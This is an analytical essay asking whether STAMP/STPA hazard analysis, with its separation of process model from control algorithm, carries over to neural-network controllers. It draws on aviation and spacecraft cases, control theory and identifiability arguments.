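# Whether STAMP's separation of control algorithm from process model holds for neural networks

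## How STAMP describes a controller, and how a neural network differs

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. Older models trace an accident back through a chain of broken parts and human errors. Leveson treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when the controls meant to keep a system within its limits are inadequate, even if nothing breaks. She argues that in most accidents involving software, the program does exactly what its engineers intended.

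Engineers apply STAMP mainly through STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards before they cause a loss. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, says STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry.

The theory and the method both describe a controller as having two parts: a process model, which represents the system under control, and a control algorithm, which determines what the controller does. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote both and can usually point to each. A neural network learns its behaviour in training, so nobody writes its decision logic, and there may be no boundary inside it between the two parts. It is therefore unclear whether STAMP's two parts, and its separate lists of what can go wrong with each, correspond to anything real in such a controller.

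### The control loop

A controller is anything that chooses actions to keep a process within limits. It may be a program, a pilot or a company's management. It sends control actions to the process, usually through actuators such as valves, and receives feedback through sensors. Leveson took four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and a model of it.

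That last item is the process model. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines it as the internal beliefs that a controller uses to make decisions. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a mind. Even a simple thermostat has a process model, which may consist of one or two variables. In Leveson's fuller account, the process model contains the current values of the system's variables, the relationships that must hold among them, and the ways the process can change state.

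The control algorithm selects actions based on the beliefs in the process model, along with earlier inputs and outputs. For human controllers, the process model is usually called the "mental model" and the control algorithm "decision-making". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a study of how people might lose control of AI, uses almost the same division, between beliefs and decision-making logic.

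In the handbook's running example, an airliner's computer, the Brake System Control Unit, automatically engages the wheel brakes when the aircraft lands or the crew abandons a takeoff. For the landing case, its process model must contain the belief "aircraft landed". The unit has no direct access to that fact, so it relies on switches that register weight on the wheels, which Leveson and Thomas pair with the belief as feedback. (For an abandoned takeoff, the feedback is the angle of the throttle lever.) If the crew has armed the system, the control algorithm issues the Brake command once the belief becomes true. The brakes slow the wheels, and the unit receives the wheel speed as new feedback.

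An analyst then asks when that command, or its absence, would be dangerous. The handbook's examples include the unit failing to brake during the landing roll and braking during a normal takeoff. STPA calls these unsafe control actions. The handbook treats it as a mistake to write "brakes when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" instead of "brakes during a normal takeoff", because a wrong belief is only one possible cause, and causes belong to the next step.

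In that next step, the analyst writes loss scenarios. In one, the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the unit is pulsing the brakes to stop a skid, and the unit concludes that the aircraft has already stopped. In another, the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway during landing, and the unit receives no touchdown indication. Both scenarios involve a wrong belief. In a third, processing delays inside the unit make the brakes come on too late, and the handbook classifies this scenario under the control algorithm.

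### Two lists of flaws

Leveson's 2004 classification gives each part of the controller its own list. Control algorithms go wrong in three ways:

- Their design is inadequate from the start, which is the entry that fits least comfortably with logic that came out of training.
- The process changes and the algorithm does not. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 with the older rocket's inertial reference software. Pacemaker designers assumed adult patients who would lie quietly in the doctor's office during programming, and then doctors began to implant the devices in children.
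- Somebody modifies the algorithm wrongly, or, where the controller is a person, habits drift.

Process models can be inconsistent with the process, incomplete or incorrect. Some are wrong from the start. Others become wrong because feedback is missing or inaccurate, or because the controller processes good feedback incorrectly. Time lags can also make a model wrong briefly. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS II, for example, has to infer other aircraft's positions from measured altitudes and message travel times, and can get them wrong. Leveson thinks that mismatches between model and process are the most common cause of accidents, at least where no component has failed, and that the most common mismatch is an incomplete model.

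*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) maps the loss of the Mars Polar Lander onto the control loop. The spacecraft's legs deployed during descent, and the vibration set off the touchdown sensors. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still some 40 metres up. The control algorithm was correct, since the engines should shut down after a landing, but the process model wrongly placed the craft on the ground.

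The other case is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told that on any fault the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the flow of cooling water was starting to increase. It held the controls where they were, so the flow stayed low and the reactor overheated. The flaw fits best in the control algorithm, since nothing in Leveson's account suggests that the computer had wrong information about the gearbox.

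The split is useful because flaws in the control algorithm and flaws in the process model need different repairs. The reactor needed another rule, and Leveson's is to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. A better oil sensor would not have helped. The lander could keep its rule for cutting the engines, but its software needed a better way to infer from leg-sensor readings that it had landed. Leveson and Thomas also warn analysts not to stop at "flawed process model", since analysts can't choose a safeguard from that phrase alone. A hydroplaning wheel, a slow signal filter and a dead sensor can each make the brake unit's process model wrongly show the aircraft as airborne, and each needs a different fix.

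### What a neural network holds, and where

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant $c$, and applies a fixed function $f$:

$$z = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + c)$$

The output $z$ is the unit's activation, which feeds the units of the next layer. The weights are the strengths of these connections, and they are set by training. The network processes an example, then an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this process replaces hand-written instructions, and that even the features the layers respond to are learned in training. In ordinary use after training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes new activations for every input.

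When the network is a controller, the mapping from what it has observed to what it does is its policy. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, which scores behaviour with a numerical reward. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, an adaptation of STPA to such controllers, give the standard objective:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \mid \pi\right]$$

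Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. No term in the formula represents the controller's beliefs. Training favours any change to the weights that raises this total, whether the change improves the controller's estimate of the situation, its choice of action or some blend of the two.

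Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a simulated drone this way for 20 million time steps to cross a forest and land. Older designs split such a task into modules for perception, path planning and motor control, which engineers can check separately. An end-to-end controller like the drone's has no designed boundaries between these functions. Senczyszyn and colleagues write that its control logic is "distributed across a neural network", so it is hard to isolate the decision behind any one action.

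A little notation shows what has gone missing. Simplified, the brake unit works in two steps:

$$m_t = U(m_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = A(m_t)$$

The sensor readings $o_t$ update the process model $m$, and the control algorithm $A$ turns the result into an action $a_t$. Engineers decide what $m$ contains. In software it may be a handful of named variables, as Leveson notes. A network with memory has equations of the same shape:

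$$h_t = F_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = G_\theta(h_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The likeness is misleading. Nobody decided what $h$ contains. It is whatever set of numbers helped to earn reward, and it may hold an estimate of the situation, a half-made choice, or both at once. $F$ may have done most of the deciding before $G$ does anything.

A neural network's weights can hold both its decision rule and lasting knowledge, such as how to interpret a sensor, how an aircraft slows on wet tarmac, and how to choose between braking and waiting. But they can't hold its estimate of the present state. The weights are the same whether an airliner is in the air or on the runway a moment later, so they cannot record which it is. The estimate has to be in something that changes from moment to moment: the activations, a memory that the network carries from step to step, or, for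 a language model, the text in its context window.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) provides good experimental support for this. The researchers trained agents without vision to find their way to a goal, and the agents succeeded about 95% of the time in new environments. The weights could not have contained maps of these environments, because the agents had not been trained in them. The researchers found the maps in the agents' memory, from which they could decode detailed layouts of free space. They also transplanted one agent's memory into a second blind agent. However, the memories kept what mattered for reaching the goal and dropped excursions and detours, so the task shapes what goes into the estimate even when the estimate is stored separately.

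Part of a language model's process model may be written in readable sentences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reasoning systems that write out intermediate steps, and agents that developers equip with memory tools. A note such as "the payment has gone through" looks much more like a conventional software variable than a pattern of activations does, but the note may not be what determines the system's action.

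A network without memory can estimate the present state only from its current input, so it loses track of anything its sensors no longer show. Weights also hold facts about the world from the time of training. Some of these go stale, which is one reason developers fine-tune deployed models or connect them to databases of recent facts. A stale fact in the weights is a process-model flaw stored alongside the decision logic. If a controller keeps learning in use, its weights also change during operation.

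Belief and decision do depend on the same trained weights, which complicates repair. For a drone that lands badly in wind, Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest training it in more varied wind or penalizing it for touching down too fast. The varied wind looks like a repair to the drone's picture of how the air behaves, and the penalty looks like a repair to its priorities. But both adjust the shared weights, so either one may also change the part it wasn't meant to repair.

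### Three senses of separation

Structural separation means that the control algorithm and the process model are physically distinct parts of the controller. The brake unit has this separation if its programmers kept the record of "landed" apart from the code that acts on it. End-to-end training does not require such a boundary in a neural network.

Functional separation means that someone can change either the control algorithm or the process model without changing the other, regardless of where the controller stores them. For example, a network would have functional separation if an engineer could switch its internal estimate from "airborne" to "landed" and the network then behaved just as it does after a real landing.

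Analytical separation means that asking what the controller took the situation to be is different from asking whether its action was right given that understanding, whatever is inside the controller. STPA's diagrams seem to require only this kind of separation, since Leveson and Thomas describe the control structure as a functional model, not a physical one.

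## Where STAMP's own texts draw the line

STAMP's line between control algorithm and process model was already blurry before anyone applied STAMP to neural networks. Leveson's 2004 paper lists some flaws under both headings. Leveson and Thomas's handbook puts one common flaw under the control algorithm in the main text, but under process model updates in an appendix. This does little harm with hand-written software, because an engineer can read the code and see what went wrong. That is much harder with a neural network, so the engineer has to rely more on how the flaw is classified.

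### Rules that count as beliefs

Leveson's theory requires every controller to contain a model of the system, but the model doesn't have to be a separate part. She writes that in an automated controller it may be "embedded in the control logic". A thermostat's model, for example, could be part of a single line of code that compares a reading with a target.

Leveson's list of what the model contains is harder to reconcile with the separation. It includes the required relationships among the system's variables, which she also calls the control laws. Her example of a safety-related control law is that the power must never be on when the access door is open. This law describes how things ought to be and is nearly an instruction, since a controller that holds it and registers an open door is only a small step from cutting the power. Elsewhere in the paper, she uses "control law" for the control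 function itself, which in theory works from the true values of the variables and sounds much more like the control algorithm.

The chemical reactor's flaw can therefore be classified in two ways, both consistent with Leveson's paper. The computer lacked a rule that water must be flowing whenever catalyst is, which can be read as a flaw in the control algorithm. But the rule is also a required relationship between two system variables, which Leveson's list places in the process model, so the flaw can also be read as an incomplete process model.

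She also defines incompleteness broadly. A process model is incomplete if it doesn't define appropriate behaviour for every possible process state or disturbance, although one would expect the control algorithm to do that. This makes her claim that mismatches between model and process are the most common cause of accidents harder to interpret, since the category includes many missing rules. The overlap persists in Thomas's teaching slides, *STPA intro* (2018), which still list required relationships among the contents of the process model.

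The two classes also overlap when a controller is created, because a design flaw can lie in either the process model or the control algorithm. According to Leveson, a process model can be wrong from the beginning, for instance because the software requirements were incorrect, and in that case the controller's design is itself flawed. A design that was inadequate from the start is also the first entry on her list for control algorithms, and her chart of control flaws includes flaws in the creation process under both headings.

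Some double listings are sensible. The first flight of Ariane 5 appears under both headings because two pieces of software went wrong in different ways. The inertial reference software, left over from Ariane 4, sent an error message. The attitude control software read the message as data, which gave it a false model of the rocket's attitude. Leveson's account of a lost Milstar satellite is a clearer case because the faulty model arrived separately from the program that used it. The launch vehicle used an incorrect process model because of erroneous inputs on a software load tape, and nobody had tested the software with the actual tape. The classes work well when an analyst can identify a component, what it received and what it did with it.

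### Where updating belongs

In the main part of their handbook, Leveson and Thomas describe a common control algorithm flaw: assuming that earlier commands have worked. For example, the automatic brake may fail to issue a Brake command because it wrongly assumes that a previous one succeeded and that the aircraft is already braking. But that assumption is a belief about the state of the process, just as "the aircraft has landed" is, so by the handbook's definition this should be a process-model flaw.

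An appendix to the handbook treats the same mistake differently. A flight control computer commands the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, to move by some number of degrees, and then assumes that it has moved. Leveson and Thomas present this as one way that updating the process model can go wrong. They also define updating as part of the control algorithm, and say it won't matter if a designer keeps the two separate.

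The notation from the previous section helps here, with the controller's own last action added to what it uses for updating:

$$m_t = U(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = A(m_t)$$

The brake unit sets "braking" to true because its last action $a_{t-1}$ was Brake, without waiting for the wheels to slow. The error is in the update rule $U$, which makes the process model $m$ wrong. The selection rule $A$ then responds correctly to that wrong model. The main part of the handbook usually classifies errors in $U$ as process-model flaws, since it includes misinterpreted feedback among them, but it makes an exception for this error. The appendix puts $U$ inside the control algorithm, so the disagreement is only about how to classify $U$.

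An engineer repairing the brake unit can ignore all this, because she can find the line that sets the variable and add a check on wheel speed. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the functions logically separate in software, since that makes the design easier to change and perhaps to verify. Training does not guarantee this separation in a neural network. Anyone asking whether a network's error lay in its control algorithm or its process model therefore has to decide first how to classify misreading the input.

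A footnote in the handbook goes further. It concerns the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a common industrial design that computes its output $u$ from the error $e$, the gap between the desired and measured values:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Engineers tune a PID controller's three gains, $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$, until the system behaves well. Leveson and Thomas count bad tuning as a process-model flaw because they say the three terms represent beliefs about the dynamics of the controlled process. Most people would probably call the whole PID formula a control algorithm.

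This makes some sense, because the right gains depend on how the process responds. But gains also reflect what the engineer wants. Two engineers who agree about a process might choose different gains because one cares more about avoiding overshoot. The three tuned numbers can therefore mix belief with preference, and we can't separate the two by inspecting the numbers alone. These gains are the nearest thing in STAMP's texts to the weights of a neural network, which training also adjusts until the behaviour is good. If a gain counts as a belief because it suits a particular process, then a trained policy's weights are beliefs too, and very little of the policy is left to count as its control algorithm.

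### Mars Polar Lander and the four classes of scenario

The Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing that had not happened, which looked like a clear process-model flaw. Leveson and Thomas report that engineers expected the legs to produce false sensor signals as they deployed, but the software requirements did not mention this. They suggest that the requirement may have been omitted because the software was not due to be running at that point. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The missing requirement therefore accounts for the process-model flaw, and an investigator who records only the flaw describes the last few seconds of the flight but leaves out the engineering that led to them.

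Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out a formal method that starts from an unsafe control action. The analyst first sorts the action's possible causes by where in the control loop something goes wrong, and only later asks what was happening inside the controller.

| Class | General form | For the lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An input correctly shows the situation, but the controller acts unsafely | The touchdown input shows the craft in the air, and the controller still commands engine cutoff |
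| 2 | The input does not adequately show the situation | The craft is in the air, and the touchdown input fails to show it |
| 3 | The controller does not send the unsafe command, but the process receives it | The lander receives a cutoff command that the controller never sent |
| 4 | The process does not receive the command, but behaves as if it had | No cutoff command arrives, and the engines stop anyway |

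Classes 3 and 4 also cover the reverse problem, where a necessary command is missing or has no effect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes the method as four guiding questions.

Thomas uses the lander to illustrate the first two classes. In the Class 2 scenario, every sensor works as specified, but the touchdown sensors respond to vibration, and the legs can vibrate in mid-air when they deploy or when the parachute opens. In the Class 1 scenario, the touchdown input correctly shows that the craft is in the air, but the software sends the cutoff command anyway. One safeguard against this is a requirement that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing indication. Thomas reports that the real software lacked this requirement, that its absence contributed to the crash, and that a safety assessment based on component failures had overlooked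 it.

One loss can fall into both classes because the false signal was brief. The input was wrong while the signal lasted. If software stores such a signal and acts on it after it has ended, the sensor correctly reads "no touchdown" at the moment of the command, and the error is in the stored record. The class therefore depends on when the analyst looks at the input. It also depends on which input the analyst looks at, because Thomas requires only one correct input for Class 1 and allows others to conflict with it. He suggests a radar altimeter as a backup. If the thruster software had also been receiving correct readings from one, the loss would have been Class 1 with respect to the altimeter and Class 2 with respect to the touchdown sensors.

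Even so, sorting scenarios into classes requires only the controller's inputs and outputs, plus independent knowledge of the true situation and of what the process received and did. An analyst can therefore do it for a neural network without examining its internals. The hard part is deciding whether an input was adequate. A touchdown switch reads on or off, but a dark camera image may contain faint traces of a pedestrian, and whether that is adequate depends on how much a competent system should be able to extract. Somebody has to set that standard, and changing it moves the boundary between Class 1 and Class 2.

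The next step does need knowledge of the inside. In Class 1, the input was right and the output was unsafe, and the analyst asks why the controller would make that decision. Thomas offers two ways to answer. The analyst can put the question to people who know the system, and in one real project this took under 15 minutes. Or the analyst can work through a generic model of a controller, looking for causes in each part:

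- its responsibilities, such as the end states it has to bring about
- its interpretation of inputs, which updates the process model
- the process model itself
- the control algorithm, or decision-making
- the controller's current state, such as a fault mode
- other inputs, which may conflict with the correct one.

Thomas's account improves on the handbook. It gives interpretation its own place, so $U$ no longer has to go under either of the older headings. It also separates goals from the rule that serves them, and allows for responsibilities that a controller develops and changes for itself.

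His examples still cross the boundaries. In one, the lander's thruster controller stops using the touchdown input once it has flagged a fault. He classifies this as a problem with updating the process model, but his possible repairs fall under four headings. Engineers could provide a way to clear the fault (responsibilities), ignore faults when issuing the cutoff command (updating), accept two agreeing sensors out of three (control algorithm) or fall back on the radar altimeter (other inputs). In the Class 2 scenario, a filter for very brief touchdown signals appears first as a new responsibility and later as a change to the control algorithm, although filtering a signal seems closest to interpretation. The idea that the two kinds of flaw need different repairs is a useful rule of thumb, but a flaw under one heading can sometimes be repaired under another.

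For a neural network, neither way of answering works as it does for code. In Thomas's example, one of the experts' answers is that the controller "is designed to default to" some action under some condition. A network's developers can describe its training data and reward, but they did not design such a default and may not know that it exists. The generic model can still suggest possible explanations, such as that a car's network failed to detect a pedestrian, or that it detected her and predicted that she would stop. With ordinary software, somebody reads the code to find out which explanation is right, but the method has no way to choose between them for a network.

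Thomas lists 14 evaluations of his method, in fields that include nuclear power, aviation, cars and online software, and reports that every application found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. Some were flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. This is good evidence that the method helps people find such scenarios, though it comes from the method's author. It doesn't show that the parts of the generic controller correspond to anything inside a real one, because a scenario can lead to a useful safeguard even if analysts assign it to the wrong part.

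### Human controllers as a precedent

STAMP has always covered human controllers, whose logic nobody wrote. Leveson separates control algorithm from process model for pilots and managers too, and says in a footnote that she is only listing the information mental models must include, not hypothesizing about how the models operate. So for people, she claims only that the two can be separated in analysis.

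The handbook says training, procedures and past experience shape a person's decision-making. In its example of a flaw in the human control algorithm, the crew receives a warning that the brake unit is faulty but leaves it on, because the operating procedures didn't include switching it off. An analyst can find this flaw by reading the procedures, without knowing what the crew was thinking.

In the appendix, Leveson and Thomas use one component for both how a person chooses actions and how they update their mental models. They say the diagram could show the two separately, but that this might lose important interactions. They also note that engineers can check whether an automated algorithm falsely assumes that a command has worked, but that this assumption is harder to rule out in human mental processing. On both points, a neural network resembles the human more than the automation.

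STAMP's separation of control algorithm from process model doesn't fully hold for neural networks. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) replaces the human control algorithm with a "decision-making process", on the grounds that people don't function using fixed algorithms. A network with frozen weights does run a fixed algorithm. Engineers can write down every operation it performs, but they lack a description of those operations in terms of beliefs and rules.

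France (2017) extended STPA in her master's thesis with a method called Engineering for Humans, because STPA gave analysts little guidance on why people behave as they do. She wanted to explain why unsafe behaviour may look appropriate to the person at the time. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the method to how pilots control an aircraft's pitch when recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the loss of Air France 447. Analysts using the method ask how the operator chose an action, what the operator believed about the system, and how the operator came to believe it. In the notation above, these questions concern $A$, $m$ and $U$.

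Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, work through an example. A car is parking itself, the computer doesn't react to an obstacle, and the driver doesn't brake. The driver may wrongly think that the parking system is on, having missed or misunderstood the moment when it switched itself off. Alternatively, the driver may know that the system is on, that it hasn't reacted yet and that an obstacle is in the way, and still not brake. Green and colleagues suggest three reasons:

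- the driver doesn't know that the brake is available while the system is on
- the driver decides to disable the system instead
- the driver is still waiting for the system to act.

They present all three as flaws in choosing an action. But the first is a false belief about the controls, and the third probably depends on a prediction that the system will stop the car, which they list elsewhere as a process-model flaw. Only the second is plainly a matter of choice. They had held three of the driver's beliefs fixed, but not all of them. An analyst can call an act a bad decision only relative to the beliefs that someone has already checked, and this will also be true for a network.

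Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, are more sceptical of the division. They studied a Dutch port where truck drivers ignored diversion signs and drove to terminals that had closed. They identified 92 unsafe control actions, then used France's three questions to find more than 400 scenarios that might explain them. They concluded that an answer to any one of the questions also answers the other two, and proposed replacing all three with a single combined question. As an example, they note that an operator's beliefs affect which action the operator chooses. This shows that choice depends on belief, which STAMP's diagram already assumes, but the two can still be distinct.

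One scenario from Phillips and colleagues illustrates this better. A driver acts on experience from a time when trucks could queue outside the terminal. The driver could have an outdated belief about where trucks may wait, or could be acting out of habit, without any belief about today's rules. The port may not need to know which, because a sign that catches the driver's attention and explains the new rule could deal with both. Phillips and colleagues designed their measures without finding out what any particular driver was thinking. They interviewed two representatives of port management and filled in the drivers' side from their own understanding of the drivers' situation.

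Hazard analysis can therefore proceed even when nobody can inspect the controller's internals, as long as it is enough to list plausible causes and guard against them all. This also holds for neural networks, but the background knowledge that makes the list plausible carries over less well. France's prompts cover fatigue, time pressure, conflicting goals, and whether the person was acting from habit, applying a rule or reasoning something out. Analysts can use them because they know a great deal about people, and Leveson and Thomas recommend bringing in human-factors experts who know more. A list based on human error may miss the ways neural networks fail.

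Organisations can also deal with people in ways they can't with most networks. Investigators can interview a pilot after an incident, and the answers are useful evidence, though fallible because some updating of mental models is subconscious. An instructor can correct a false belief in one sentence and expect the pilot to apply the correction in situations the lesson never mentioned. Employers can hold staff to written procedures. Leveson warns that people almost never follow these exactly, so a procedure is a poor description of what a person will do, but it gives the analyst a standard to compare the behaviour with. A language model that works from written instructions comes closer to this than a network that turns camera images into steering commands.

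In other ways a network is easier to study than a person, because engineers can copy it, record every activation, and rerun it from the same moment with one detail of the input changed.

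## What theory says can be recovered from a controller's behaviour

An analyst who can't look inside a controller generally can't work out its process model and control algorithm separately, even if she can feed it any inputs and watch it for as long as she likes. This is true even of controllers far simpler than a neural network. Assumptions about the controller can help, but the most useful one is that either the process model or the control algorithm is sound, which is often what she wanted to find out.

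### Estimating and acting in linear control

Control engineers know of one case in which the control algorithm and the process model can be cleanly separated. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) lists its main conditions. The process and sensors are linear, so the next state and the measurements are weighted sums of the current variables. The random disturbances and sensor noise are Gaussian, with zero mean and no correlation over time. The controller minimises a quadratic function, usually squared deviation from the target plus squared effort.

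Under these conditions, the best possible controller consists of an estimator followed by a gain. The estimator, called a Kalman filter, turns the measurements into an estimate of the state, and the gain multiplies this estimate to produce the action. Engineers call this result the separation principle. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), an engineer can design the gain as if she knew the state exactly, design the filter from the sensor and noise models, and then combine them. This is functional separation, at least at the design stage, because if she later learns that a sensor is noisier than she thought, she recomputes only the filter.

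The two calculations do, however, share the equation for how the process behaves, and only that. STAMP puts this equation in the process model. If it is wrong, an engineer needs to recompute the gain as well as the filter, so even in this ideal case a flaw in the process model can affect the control algorithm.

The principle works because the controller's actions don't affect how uncertain its estimate is. In practice, they often do. A driver who edges forward at a blind junction, for example, is acting partly to see. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) examines one such case, in which the measurement depends on the action multiplied by the state, and finds that an estimator followed by a gain is no longer the best controller. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) extends the principle to non-Gaussian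 noise, while noting that many early treatments took inadmissible shortcuts. But people mostly train neural networks for tasks that are far from linear.

### One controller, several sets of parts

The separation principle tells an engineer how to build a controller from two parts. It doesn't let her recover the parts from the finished controller. Take a car that drifts out of its lane, where $x$ is its distance from the centre, $u$ is the steering correction, $w$ is the effect of gusts and $v$ is sensor noise:

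$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t), \qquad y(t) = x(t) + v(t)$$

Without steering, any deviation grows by 20% per step. The controller keeps an estimate $\hat{x}$, corrects it with each measurement, and steers in proportion to it:

$$\hat{x}(t+1) = 1.2\,\hat{x}(t) + u(t) + L\,[y(t) - \hat{x}(t)], \qquad u(t) = -K\,\hat{x}(t)$$

The estimator gain $L$ sets how far a surprising measurement moves the estimate, and the control gain $K$ sets how hard the car steers. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

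$$\hat{x}(t+1) = (1.2 - K - L)\,\hat{x}(t) + L\,y(t)$$

and multiplying through by $-K$ gives

$$u(t+1) = (1.2 - K - L)\,u(t) - KL\,y(t)$$

The estimate has dropped out, and the gains now appear only as a sum and a product. Swapping their values therefore changes nothing. With $K = 0.8$ and $L = 0.5$, or with $K = 0.5$ and $L = 0.8$, the controller obeys

$$u(t+1) = -0.1\,u(t) - 0.4\,y(t)$$

No experiment on the sensor input can distinguish the two versions, because this equation describes everything the controller does once it has started. Yet their estimates of the car's position differ. For example, when the steering command is $-0.4$, the estimate is 0.5 off centre in the first version and 0.8 in the second.

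Working backwards through the formulas for the optimal gains shows that the two versions also suit designers with different priorities and beliefs. The first is best for a designer who gives squared deviation and squared effort about equal weight and thinks the gusts have about a ninth of the variance of the sensor noise. The second is best for one who gives squared effort almost nine times the weight of squared deviation and thinks the two variances are about equal. These differences cancel out exactly in the car's behaviour. If the car weaves because it overreacts to noisy readings, one investigator can say that it steers too hard, and another that it gives its sensor readings too much weight.

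There are more possibilities if the controller's model of the car might also be wrong. Suppose that in this model deviations grow by a factor $a$ instead of 1.2. The same behaviour then requires only $K + L = a + 0.1$ and $KL = 0.4$.

| Believed factor $a$ | $K$ | $L$ | Estimate when $u = -0.4$ | Factor by which the controller would expect its estimation error to change each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
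| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | about 1.29 | about 0.31 | about 0.31 | about 1.19 |

The last row fits the behaviour but is a strange combination. According to its own process model, this controller's estimation errors would grow by 19% per step, and a competent designer who believed the factor was 1.5 would have chosen a larger $L$. If the analyst requires the controller to be stable under its own process model, a positive $a$ must lie between about 1.165 and 1.364. This narrows the options considerably, but it assumes that the gains suit the process model and so rules out one kind of flaw in advance.

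The example generalises to other controllers. *Observer Based Block Realizations of Stabilizing Output Controllers* (Antsaklis, 1987) describes how to rewrite a controller that stabilises a given process as an estimator plus a gain. *Exact observer-based structures for arbitrary compensators* (Alazard and Apkarian, 1999) gives techniques for finding this form for linear controllers that store any number of variables. The rewriting has conditions, such as needing a model of the process to start from. *Direct Versus Indirect Observer-Based H Control Design* (Yagoubi and Chevrel, 2002) says that it is easy for most controllers that store as many variables as the process has, but requires some restrictive conditions.

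The lane-keeping car shows how a condition can fail. The controller $u(t+1) = -0.1\,u(t) - 0.5\,y(t)$ also keeps the car in its lane. With the correct factor of 1.2, it would need $K + L = 1.3$ and $KL = 0.5$, but no real numbers satisfy both. With the wrong factor of 1.4, $K = 1$ and $L = 0.5$ fit exactly. An analyst who insisted on this simple form would conclude that a working controller had an incorrect model of the car.

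Engineers can still find it useful to rewrite a controller as an estimator plus a gain, even if nobody designed it that way. The lecture slides *Synthèse de correcteur* (2011) list wind monitoring with a flight control law among the applications. This usefulness supports analytical separation. But because several descriptions fit the same controller, a successful description is poor evidence that the parts exist inside it.

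### A belief and a priority in one decision

The same ambiguity arises in a single choice. A car's controller has to decide whether to brake for a pedestrian who might step into the road. Braking costs 5, in whatever units the controller uses. If the pedestrian steps out with probability $p$ and the harm of not braking is then $H$, the controller should brake when

$$pH > 5$$

Suppose the car doesn't brake. Its controller may have put the probability at 0.02 and the harm at 100, or the probability at 0.2 and the harm at 10. The expected harm is 2 either way, so both explain the behaviour equally well. If the true probability was 0.2 and the proper value for the harm was 100, the first controller had a flawed process model and the second had the wrong priorities. Wrong priorities would probably count in STAMP as a flaw in the control algorithm.

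Making braking cheaper or dearer doesn't help, because both controllers start to brake when the cost falls below 2. The general form of the problem is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(a,s)\right]$$

where $u(a,s)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Anyone can replace the beliefs $p$ with other beliefs $q$, provided that $q$ isn't zero where $p$ is positive, and adjust the values so that every action scores the same as before. Economists discuss this under the name of state-dependent utility. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a sufficiently consistent set of choices determines a unique set of beliefs, but his proof requires the value of an outcome to be the same in every state of the world. Choices alone can't confirm that this is so.

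Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider agents that may also choose badly, and treat their behaviour as the result of a planner applied to a reward. A planner that is good at maximising a reward behaves exactly like one that is perfectly bad at maximising its opposite. A careful driver therefore behaves just like someone who wants to kill people but always chooses the action least likely to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. People rule them out using what they already know about drivers.

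An analyst of a trained network also has background knowledge, since the developers wrote the reward. But the reward specifies how much harm was supposed to matter in training, and the trained policy may weigh harm differently, especially in situations that were rare in training. An analyst who reads $H = 100$ in the reward code therefore can't simply put 100 into the inequality.

### Sharing out the blame for a loss

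Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove a related limit for controllers that do have a separate world model, which is the machine-learning term for a model that predicts what each action will lead to. They define how much of a loss each part caused. Let $\hat{J}$ be what the controller earns, $J^\circ$ what the same decision rule would earn with a perfect world model, and $J^*$ the best return available. Then

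$$J^* - \hat{J} = (J^* - J^\circ) + (J^\circ - \hat{J})$$

The first bracket is the loss that would remain even with correct beliefs, so it is due to the decision rule. The second is the change in loss caused by the wrong beliefs. It can be negative, since a wrong belief sometimes compensates for a poor rule.

Zhu and colleagues prove that watching the controller may not reveal these quantities, which seem to be what a STAMP analyst needs. In a version of their example, a controller has three possible actions, and the third always earns 10. The world model predicts that all three earn nothing. The decision rule compares only the first two and chooses the first if they tie. The controller therefore always chooses the first action, which earns nothing, as predicted.

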